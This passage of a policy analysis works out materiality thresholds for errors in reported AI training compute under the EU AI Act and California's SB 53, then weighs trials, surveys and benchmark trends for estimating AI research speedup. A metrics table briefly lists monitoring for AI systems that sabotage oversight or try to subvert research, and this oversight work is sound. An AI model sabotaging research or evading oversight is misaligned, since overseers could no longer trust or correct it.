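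The Commission does not appear to have changed the margin since July 2025. A July 2026 summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still describes the guidelines' criterion of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission could also use such requests to obtain a compute figure below 10²⁵ FLOP, since a provider that believes its model is under that threshold has nothing to notify.

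### Two ways to estimate compute

In the hardware method, compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 9,000 chips for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40 percent. The training compute is 9,000 × 2.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

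The main source of error is utilisation. The developer can take the number of chips and the running time from its records and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, but utilisation depends on how often the chips wait for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for most language models. If the developer in the example assumed 40 percent but the true average was 45, training used 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

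In one example in its guidelines, the Commission calculates that training a model for 370,000 chip-hours took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming a utilisation of 50 percent. At 20 percent the answer would be 2.6 × 10²³, and at 60 percent it would be 7.9 × 10²³. Outsiders often have to guess utilisation, but a developer can measure it during the run, so a checker should ask for the logs and not accept a typical value.

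Developers can also get the peak speed wrong. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the data sheet lists both speeds. A developer that copies the wrong one will misstate its compute by a factor of about 2.

The design method, C ≈ 6 × P × D, needs only the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, which is again 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

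Most large errors with this method come from putting the wrong P or D into the formula. The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 100 billion for each token, P should be 100 billion. A developer who enters 400 billion gets 3.6 × 10²⁵ instead of 9.0 × 10²⁴.

The number of tokens has to include repetitions. In another of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Counting the data only once would understate compute by a factor of 164.

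Because the two methods use different records, comparing them can expose mistakes. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For example, if the design method gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ and the hardware method gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the model is over the threshold.

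Reporting both estimates is a good idea, but averaging them is harder to defend. If one estimate is wrong because somebody copied the wrong peak speed, the developer should correct it rather than average it with the right one. Averaging also cannot account for an activity that the developer left out of both estimates.

### Disagreement about what to count

Two developers with perfect records could still report very different totals for the same model, because experts disagree about which activities to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count nearly all the compute they use to develop a model. The Commission leaves out several activities that this would include, and Erben and colleagues leave out more.

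| Activity | Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final training run | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic text | counts, including discarded examples | counts | does not count |
| Training a "teacher" model for the new one to imitate (distillation) | does not count | counts | does not count |
| Failed experiments | do not count | count | do not count |
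| Training the model only to refuse criminal requests | counts | does not count | counts |

Suppose the 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example covers only the final training run, and the developer also used 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP on private synthetic text, 6 × 10²⁴ on training a teacher model and 3 × 10²⁴ on failed experiments. The total is 9.0 × 10²⁴ under the framework of Erben and colleagues, 1.008 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's guidelines, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ under the principles of Casper and colleagues. The highest total is more than twice the lowest, even with no measurement error.

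Casper and colleagues favour a broad count because developers could otherwise move work into exempt activities. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of a more powerful model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer could likewise train a large teacher model, use it to improve a smaller one, and leave the teacher's training out of the smaller model's total.

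The narrower counts are easier to check. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic text in general because other developers could reuse it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A broad count also requires someone to decide which of a company's many experiments belong to which model. Casper and colleagues accept that some such ambiguity is inevitable.

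A materiality level cannot settle this disagreement, so the regulator has to choose a counting rule first. Under the Commission's rule, leaving out the teacher model is correct and leaving out the private synthetic text is a misstatement.

The guidelines are less clear about whether the 30 percent margin excuses such an omission. A provider could argue that it does, because the Commission calls it an "overall error margin" and the compute omitted for synthetic text is only 12 percent of the reported 9.0 × 10²⁴. But the margin depends on the provider's best judgement, and a provider that knows the guidelines count synthetic data can hardly omit it in good faith. The Commission could settle this by limiting the margin to measurement error, as the emissions rules do with permitted uncertainty.

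### Three errors for testing a rule

The following three errors would need different treatment from a regulator. Unless stated otherwise, percentages are of the reported figure.

- **The borderline model:** A developer reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but forgot the synthetic text. The true total is 12 percent higher, at 1.008 × 10²⁵, so the model is over the EU threshold.
- **The large model:** A developer reports 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 12 percent too high. The true total is 2.64 × 10²⁶. This is still above both the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶, so none of the developer's duties change.
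- **The safety line:** A developer correctly reports that it used 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and breaks the total down by purpose. Safety research really took 1 percent, or 10²⁵, but the developer reports 3 × 10²⁵ because it put some product work in the wrong category. The error is only 2 percent of the yearly total, but it is twice the true amount of safety research.

The error in the borderline model should clearly count as material, and the one in the large model should not. The safety line matters if somebody relies on it, for instance if the developer has promised to devote 3 percent of its compute to safety. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires such a yearly breakdown, but Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce auditable, itemised reports of the compute used for their models.

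Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish "tolerable error margins", which is close to proposing a materiality level, but they give no numbers. The four rules below are illustrations based on the practices of auditors and emissions verifiers.

### A flat percentage, or one that depends on size

The simplest rule would apply the customary 5 percent threshold to each total that a developer reports. The borderline model's 12 percent error would be material, as it should be. But the large model's error would also be material, although it affects nothing, and the safety-line error would not be, because it is only 2 percent of the total.

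Reported compute is off by 12 percent for both the borderline model and the large model, so any flat percentage threshold counts both errors as material or neither.

A 5 percent level is also hard to apply to compute as developers report it, because rounding to two significant figures can change a number by almost 5 percent. For example, a true total of 1.049 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 1.0 × 10²⁵. In the Commission's example of the model trained on repeated data, the inputs multiply to 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, but the guidelines give the total as 1.5 × 10²³, about 4 percent less. A regulator that adopted a 5 percent level would have to ask for a third significant figure.

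The regulator could instead set a lower percentage for larger developers, as the EU does for larger emitters. Suppose the level is 5 percent for developers that use up to 10²⁶ FLOP a year and 2 percent for those that use more. The large model's error then exceeds the level by even more. The error in the safety line is exactly 2 percent of the total, so it still does not exceed the level.

A missing tonne of emissions matters equally at every site, but the importance of missing FLOP depends on how close the model is to a threshold. An error of 10²⁴ FLOP can hide the fact that a duty applies when a model's reported compute is just under the threshold, but not when it is far above. The developer's size has little to do with whether an error has this effect.

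Tiers could do harm if the regulator also used the developer's yearly compute as the benchmark. For a developer that uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year, the 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP missing from the borderline model's report is about 0.1 percent of the yearly total. That omission would be immaterial at any level a regulator is likely to choose, even though the model is over the threshold. The benchmark therefore has to be each model's compute.

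Tiers defined in FLOP would also go out of date. If a developer's compute grows fourfold every year, it goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. A regulator that wanted only the largest developers in the strict tier would have to keep raising the boundary.

Small developers may still deserve gentler treatment, because they have fewer staff to keep records. A regulator could ask them for less paperwork instead of giving them a looser materiality level, which would weaken the check on a small developer whose model is close to a threshold.

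### A level that tightens near a threshold

A regulator could set the materiality level according to how far the reported figure is from the nearest threshold that triggers a duty. For example, the level could equal that distance as a percentage of the reported figure, capped at 30 percent.

The borderline model was reported at 9.0 × 10²⁴, which is 1.0 × 10²⁴ below the EU threshold. That gap is 11.1 percent of the reported figure, so a 12 percent error is material. The large model was reported at 3 × 10²⁶, and the nearest threshold is California's 10²⁶. Only an error of at least 67 percent would reach that threshold, so the materiality level is set at the 30 percent maximum and a 12 percent error is immaterial. The rule gives the right answer for both models, which no flat percentage can do because the error is 12 percent in both cases.

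A checker could plan the work as an auditor does. With performance materiality set at 75 percent of the 11.1 percent materiality level, the checker would look for errors above 8.3 percent in the borderline model's figure. The lower cutoff leaves some room for smaller omissions that could together push the model over the threshold. The checker would then add up the remaining errors and compare the total with 11.1 percent.

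The rule becomes impractical very close to a threshold. If a developer reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the materiality level is only 1 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, an uncertainty of half a percentage point changes the total by 1.25 percent, so no checker could confirm that the model is below the threshold.

The regulator would then have to decide whether uncertainty should count against the developer. Emissions authorities use conservative estimates when a factory's records are inadequate, and an AI regulator could do the same. If the plausible range extended above the threshold, the developer would have to either narrow it with better evidence or accept the duties. The Commission's guidelines already take a similar approach to models still in training, where a provider may have to notify the Commission if it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to reach 10²⁵.

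The developer could then argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt. But even a developer that had notified "just in case" would have to keep complying with its duties while the Commission considered the argument.

The regulator might also treat understatements and overstatements differently. An understatement can hide a duty, while an overstatement usually hurts only the developer that made it, though it can sometimes mislead other companies. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the large model, that limit is 10²⁶ FLOP based on the reported figure, but 8.8 × 10²⁵ based on the true one. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model would wrongly conclude that it had no duties. This will be rare, because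 few companies can afford so much compute, but a checker should know about every threshold that depends on the reported figure.

One advantage of the rule is that it adjusts automatically when lawmakers move a threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU's 10²⁵ threshold raised to ease the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the borderline model would be far below it and its 12 percent error would become immaterial.

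This approach does not help with the safety line, because no duty begins at a particular amount of safety research and there is therefore no threshold to measure from. The materiality level for the yearly total stays at 30 percent.

### A level for each line

A fourth possibility is to apply a percentage threshold to each line of the report separately. At 10 percent, the error in the safety line is plainly material, because the overstatement is 67 percent of the reported 3 × 10²⁵. A reader may care about one line far more than its share of the total suggests, as investors may with a company division that managers have told them to watch.

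The errors for the borderline model and the large model are both material at 10 percent, and raising the threshold to 15 percent would make both immaterial.

Applying the materiality level to every line would be wasteful as well. A developer might list a category that accounts for 0.01 percent of its compute, and the checker would have to confirm that figure to within 0.001 percent of the total. Developers would start reporting fewer, broader categories. The regulator should therefore name the lines it uses and say what it uses them for.

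The table compares the results.

| Rule | Borderline model | Large model | Safety line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator needs | material | not material | material |
| Flat 5 percent | material | material | not material |
| 5 or 2 percent, by developer size | material | material | not material |
| Distance to the nearest threshold, up to 30 percent | material | not material | not material |
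| 10 percent of each line | material | material | material |

None of the four rules handles all three cases correctly, but a combination of two does. The regulator could set the materiality limit at the distance to the nearest threshold for each model's training compute, and at 10 percent for the few other lines it has said it relies on. The 10 percent is arbitrary and should depend on how the regulator uses the figure. If it only wants to know whether a developer uses closer to 1 percent or 10 percent of its compute on safety, it could tolerate an error of 50 percent.

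### Errors measured in days

A regulator may also use compute reports to follow how quickly the most advanced models are growing. For that purpose, it helps to convert an error into time. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, an error of size e corresponds to

days = 365 × ln(1 + e) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is the time the trend takes to grow by the amount of the error.

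The growth rate has to be current. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so g = 4 is a reasonable illustration, but growth may have changed since then. The table also shows the result for g = 2 and, for each size of error, the lowest reported figure at which actual compute could have crossed 10²⁵.

| Error | Days at g = 4 | Days at g = 2 | Lowest report that could hide a crossing |
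|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 10 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5% | 13 | 26 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 12% | 30 | 60 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 69 | 138 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |

A regulator can use the formula in reverse to work out how much error it can accept. At g = 4, if it can tolerate being a month out of date about the most advanced models, it can accept an error of about 12 percent. If it could act only once a year anyway, even a 30 percent error would be harmless.

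Consistency matters more than accuracy for following a trend. If a developer leaves out the same 12 percent of its compute every year, its reported growth is still correct. If it leaves out synthetic data one year and includes it the next, fourfold growth appears as almost 4.5-fold. A regulator could therefore treat an unannounced change in the counting method as material even when both totals are within the margin.

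Converting an error into months of growth doesn't help decide whether a duty applies. The borderline model's error equals only a month of growth at g = 4, but it still puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Is so much precision pointless?

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so there is a good argument that regulators should not worry about errors of a few percent. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used only about 2 percent of the original compute. The same proportion of extra compute might make no difference to another model. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

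Erben and colleagues also point out that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of 10. They would let developers leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if these total less than 20 percent of training compute and the regulator hasn't asked about them. They got 20 percent by rounding up from about 18 percent, the disagreement that remains between the two estimation methods after averaging.

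Under the AI Act, the Commission can also correct a wrong classification by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk or exempting one above it. If the threshold is only a first filter, a few misclassified models may not matter much.

But once a law attaches duties to a number, errors in that number matter even if it measures risk only roughly. A speed limit is a rough guide to danger too, and where the limit is 50, driving at 51 is hardly riskier than driving at 49. The police still calibrate their cameras, because only the faster driver gets a fine. If developers could understate their compute by 12 percent without consequence, an honest developer at 1.008 × 10²⁵ would have to evaluate its model and report serious incidents, while a careless competitor with an identical model would not. The Commission could designate the competitor's model, but only after learning that the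 model needed attention.

Under the 20 percent allowance, the developer of the borderline model could leave out the synthetic text, which is about 11 percent of the true total, and stay under the threshold. Random measurement errors are as likely to raise a total as to lower it, but leaving something out always lowers it. The size of the measurement noise is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer should be free to omit.

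The objection is right about models far from any threshold. Nobody needs to know whether a model used 2.64 × 10²⁶ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a flat 5 percent rule would waste a lot of effort on finding out. If the materiality level tightens near a threshold, only developers just below one have to be precise, and a developer that finds the extra precision too expensive can notify the Commission and accept the duties.

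## How precisely can research speedup be measured?

A developer can check a compute figure against its chip logs, but no log records how fast research would have gone without AI. Estimates of research speedup are therefore indirect, and they range from below 1, meaning AI slowed people down, to about 12. Much of that range arises because people use "speedup" for different quantities.

### Three quantities called speedup

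Suppose a researcher used to spend five hours writing the code for an experiment and now spends one, because an AI system writes most of it. The speedup on that task is 5.

The researcher's total output rises by less, because coding is only part of the job. If coding used to fill 20 hours of a 40-hour week, the same work now takes 4 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. Output per researcher has risen by a factor of 40 ÷ 24, or 1.67. The general formula is

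total = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of working time that the affected tasks took up before AI, and s is the speedup on those tasks. In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 5.

A modest error in p, the share of the week spent coding, changes the total speedup a lot. If coding took up 60 percent of the week instead of 50, the total would be 1.92, which is 15 percent higher. An error in s, the speedup in coding itself, matters less here, although trials of AI tools mostly measure s. If AI made coding ten times as fast instead of five, the total would rise only to 1.82, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2.

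It is also easy to measure p at the wrong time. Once AI has taken over most of the coding, the researcher spends 4 of every 24 working hours coding, or 17 percent. Using that share from today's time sheets in the formula would give a total speedup of 1.15 instead of 1.67.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they tend to do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saved looks large, but the dashboard isn't very important and the researcher might never have built it without AI. METR therefore distinguishes a gain in speed from a gain in the value of the work, and expects the gain in speed to be larger.

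The third quantity is the rate of overall AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and faster coding does not provide more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers' output rises by a factor of 1.67 and the compute for experiments stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.67^0.55, or about 1.32.

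Models also improve because developers train them with more compute. If larger training runs used to produce half of all progress and better software the other half, and only the software half speeds up, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.32 = 1.16 times as fast. In this example, a company could truthfully report a speedup of 5, 1.67, 1.32 or 1.16.

Cotra does a similar calculation in reverse. If overall progress doubles because of software alone, software progress must have become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the necessary figure may be about 10. Cotra considers this very uncertain, and different exponents would change it substantially.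 Still, the same company in the same month could have a speedup of 2 in overall progress and 10 in labour.

A regulator needs the rate of overall progress to predict how soon more dangerous models will arrive, but needs something closer to output per researcher to judge whether human reviewers can keep up with the code and experiments they have to check.

### Timing work with and without AI

A randomised trial provides the comparison that other methods lack. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. That is a speedup factor of 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its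 effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22 with a wide interval of 0.92 to 1.61. For the 47 new developers, the speedup was 1.04, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.18. Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

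METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

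A single task of that kind can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, and ten other tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI. The eleven tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 hours with it, a speedup of 1.82. If the developer left the big task out of the trial, the measured speedup would be exactly 1.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a speedup of 6 percent across all submitted tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can predict where AI helps, the tasks they withheld probably had even larger gains.

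Timing the work has also become harder. Developers often did something unrelated while an AI agent worked on their task, and some struggled to say how long the task had taken. METR has considered assigning fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none, which would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

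Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the speedup on software tasks in open-source projects. Inferring the pace of research at an AI company from that speedup would still require estimates of p and the effect of limited compute.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one in a week. They can also cover work that is hard to time, such as deciding which experiment to run. But respondents have to imagine how their last month would have gone without AI, and the 2025 trial suggests people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

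Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways, and the median multipliers ranged from 1.4 to 2. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced in the same month without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should have answered one half to the second, but the answers were often inconsistent.

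Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's trial, which was under way at about that time, found a slowdown. This is a reason to be cautious about the respondents' estimates, but it does not prove them wrong, because the two groups were different.

The sample may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

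AI companies' own surveys have often been small. METR notes that Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, while a later one polled 130 people on Slack. In a survey of 18 people, one person who answers 20 instead of 2 raises the mean by 1. The choice of average matters too, because a company could publish either the median or the mean without misstating anything. A forum post by wunan quotes a summary of one Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2 and a mean above 3.

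Reported gains at Anthropic have since grown quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that staff estimates of the speedup in coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12x from the company's internal models.

Lifland and his co-authors suspect that staff overestimate the gain. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for coding was 2, half of what the staff reported. Lifland's group trusts the trend more than the size of the reported gain, because a steady bias would not by itself produce such a steep rise. That is reasonable if the same kind of people answer the same question every time, but with samples this small, some of the rise may reflect who replied.

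METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, surveying enough people, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on employees' views of their own work. These changes would probably reduce the bias, but managers, like employees, cannot observe how the same month would have gone without AI.

Measuring output directly does not avoid the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce their code without AI. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer has the same weakness as a measure of research speedup.

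### Comparing progress with the past

Another approach is to compare how fast a company's models are improving with how fast they improved in an earlier period. METR's assessment of Anthropic relies partly on this method, using AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

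The estimate also depends on which models METR included, and the confidence interval does not cover that uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who could see only the released models would therefore have reported a figure about 10 percent lower.

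The choice of earlier period can matter just as much. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before that change, 15 points a year after it, and 24 points a year now. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as in the first period and 1.6 times as fast as in the second.

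Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Lorica points out that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to messier work.

To estimate a research speedup from this acceleration, METR had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80 percent of it is much less certain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate, according to Cotra.

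The best-known estimate of the speedup due to AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speedup at 1.7 for Anthropic in November 2026. They derived this from METR's figures of a doubled pace and 80 percent, so their estimate is not independent evidence.

The speedup figure also depends on which comparison is used. The 1.7 is the ratio of the doubled pace to the pace Anthropic would have reached without AI. Calculating how much AI alone would have raised the old pace instead gives 1.8, which is 8 percent higher than the unrounded 1.67.

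The estimate surprised the forecasters who made it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. One version of the new forecast assumes that the speedup was 1.2 in May. If so, it rose by about 40 percent in six months, and an average for the whole year would not describe either May or November well.

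Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also speeds up research. Counting the compute's contribution separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. At half, the pace without AI would be 1.5, and the speedup would be 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33.

This is partly a disagreement about what "without AI" means. Suppose AI triples researchers' effective labour, and the company responds by doubling its compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, software progress becomes 3^0.55 × 2^0.45, or 2.5 times as fast. If the company would have bought the extra chips anyway, AI accounts for only a factor of 1.8. If it bought them because of AI, AI arguably accounts for the whole 2.5. Measurement can't settle which figure is right until someone specifies how much compute the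 company would have had without AI.

### What a company's records can show

A regulator might prefer figures that a checker can trace to a document. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The metrics differ widely in how much judgement they require.

| Main source | Metrics | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | researcher headcount and performance; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval | other causes can move the figures |
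| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; compute needed for a given score | test tasks differ from real research |
| Monitoring of daily work | researchers' time by activity; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | someone has to classify each item |
| Staff surveys | use of AI and productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | answers are subjective |

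Headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share are the easiest to measure. Companies know how many researchers they employ, and they already track compute to manage costs. The capital share is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending, including salaries. If a company spends $7 billion on research compute and $3 billion on other research costs, its capital share is 70 percent.

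None of the three directly measures speedup. If chip prices doubled and the company bought the same number of chips, its capital share would rise to 82 percent without any additional automation. Headcount might fall because AI has replaced researchers, or rise because each researcher has become more valuable. A shift of compute towards the company's internal AI agents is a better sign of automation, but someone must decide which jobs on the cluster count as research. Even the records of researchers' performance are largely a matter of judgement.

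Chan and colleagues also warn that automation and progress may not move together. Under the formula for total output, if AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast, the total speedup is about 9, and if it does the same for 99 percent, the total is about 50. Increasing the automated share by a tenth therefore raises the speedup more than fivefold. The last tasks to be automated, such as choosing the direction of research, may also be the hardest to find in a company's records.

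Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could corroborate the results or run the surveys. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company.

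### How far the current estimates differ

The table converts changes in working time into speedups.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| METR, trial in early 2025 | time on software tasks | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, trial from August 2025, returning developers | time on software tasks | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, same trial, new developers | time on software tasks | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
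| METR, survey in early 2026 | speed of work, self-reported | 3 |
| METR, same survey | value of work, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | speed of coding, self-reported | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, late 2026 | gain from internal models, self-reported | about 12 |
| Bot Mutiny, on METR's assessment | Anthropic's progress against its past, all causes | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Anthropic's progress, due to AI | 1.7 |

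Many of these numbers are compatible because they describe different people, dates and quantities. But estimates also disagree when those are the same, which is a bigger problem for a regulator. For example, the speedup from AI in Anthropic's overall progress in late 2026 could be about 1.2 or about 2.1, depending on the inputs. The lower figure uses METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4, and an AI share of one half. The higher figure uses the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, and an AI share of 80 percent.

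If Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 and a checker calculated 1.4, the checker could not call the report wrong, because both figures are consistent with the evidence. A 5 percent materiality threshold on a reported 1.7 would be 0.085, about a tenth of the width of the range from 1.2 to 2.1. A check at that threshold could catch an arithmetic error or a missing set of benchmark scores, but not an estimate that was far from the truth without any such error.

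## What size of error in reported research speedup should count as material?

Suppose a developer reports a research speedup of 1.20 when the true figure is 1.26. The true multiplier is only 5 percent higher than the reported one, but the true acceleration, meaning the part above 1, is 30 percent higher (0.26 instead of 0.20). A regulator that sets a materiality level of 10 percent therefore has to specify whether it applies to the multiplier or the acceleration.

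### Percentages or months

The regulator could also measure the error in months of progress. If the speedup applies to AI progress as a whole, a developer with a multiplier of 1.20 makes as much progress in a year as it would in 14.4 months without AI. At 1.26, the figure is 15.1 months, so the error is worth about three weeks of progress a year. The table shows how large a 5 percent error in the multiplier is on each benchmark as the speedup grows.

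| Reported | True | Error in the excess over 1 | Error in months of progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.26 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2.00 | 2.10 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 5.00 | 5.25 | 6% | 3 |
| 10.00 | 10.50 | 6% | 6 |

A materiality threshold of 5 percent of the multiplier is too loose for both small and large speedups. It would let a developer report a speedup of 1.04 when AI has no effect, and at a speedup of 10 it would allow an error equal to half a year of progress every year.

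Setting the threshold as a percentage of the excess over 1 solves the problem at the low end but creates the one auditors have when profit is close to zero. At a reported speedup of 1.02, a 5 percent threshold is 0.001, which no method could detect, and at exactly 1 the threshold is zero.

A limit of one month of progress a year is a fixed amount, equal to 0.083 on the speedup multiplier, rather than a percentage. At a speedup of 10, that is less than 1 percent of the multiplier, which is far tighter than anyone can measure. At a speedup of 1.05, it is more than the whole acceleration of 0.05, so a developer could report no effect when there was one and still be within the limit.

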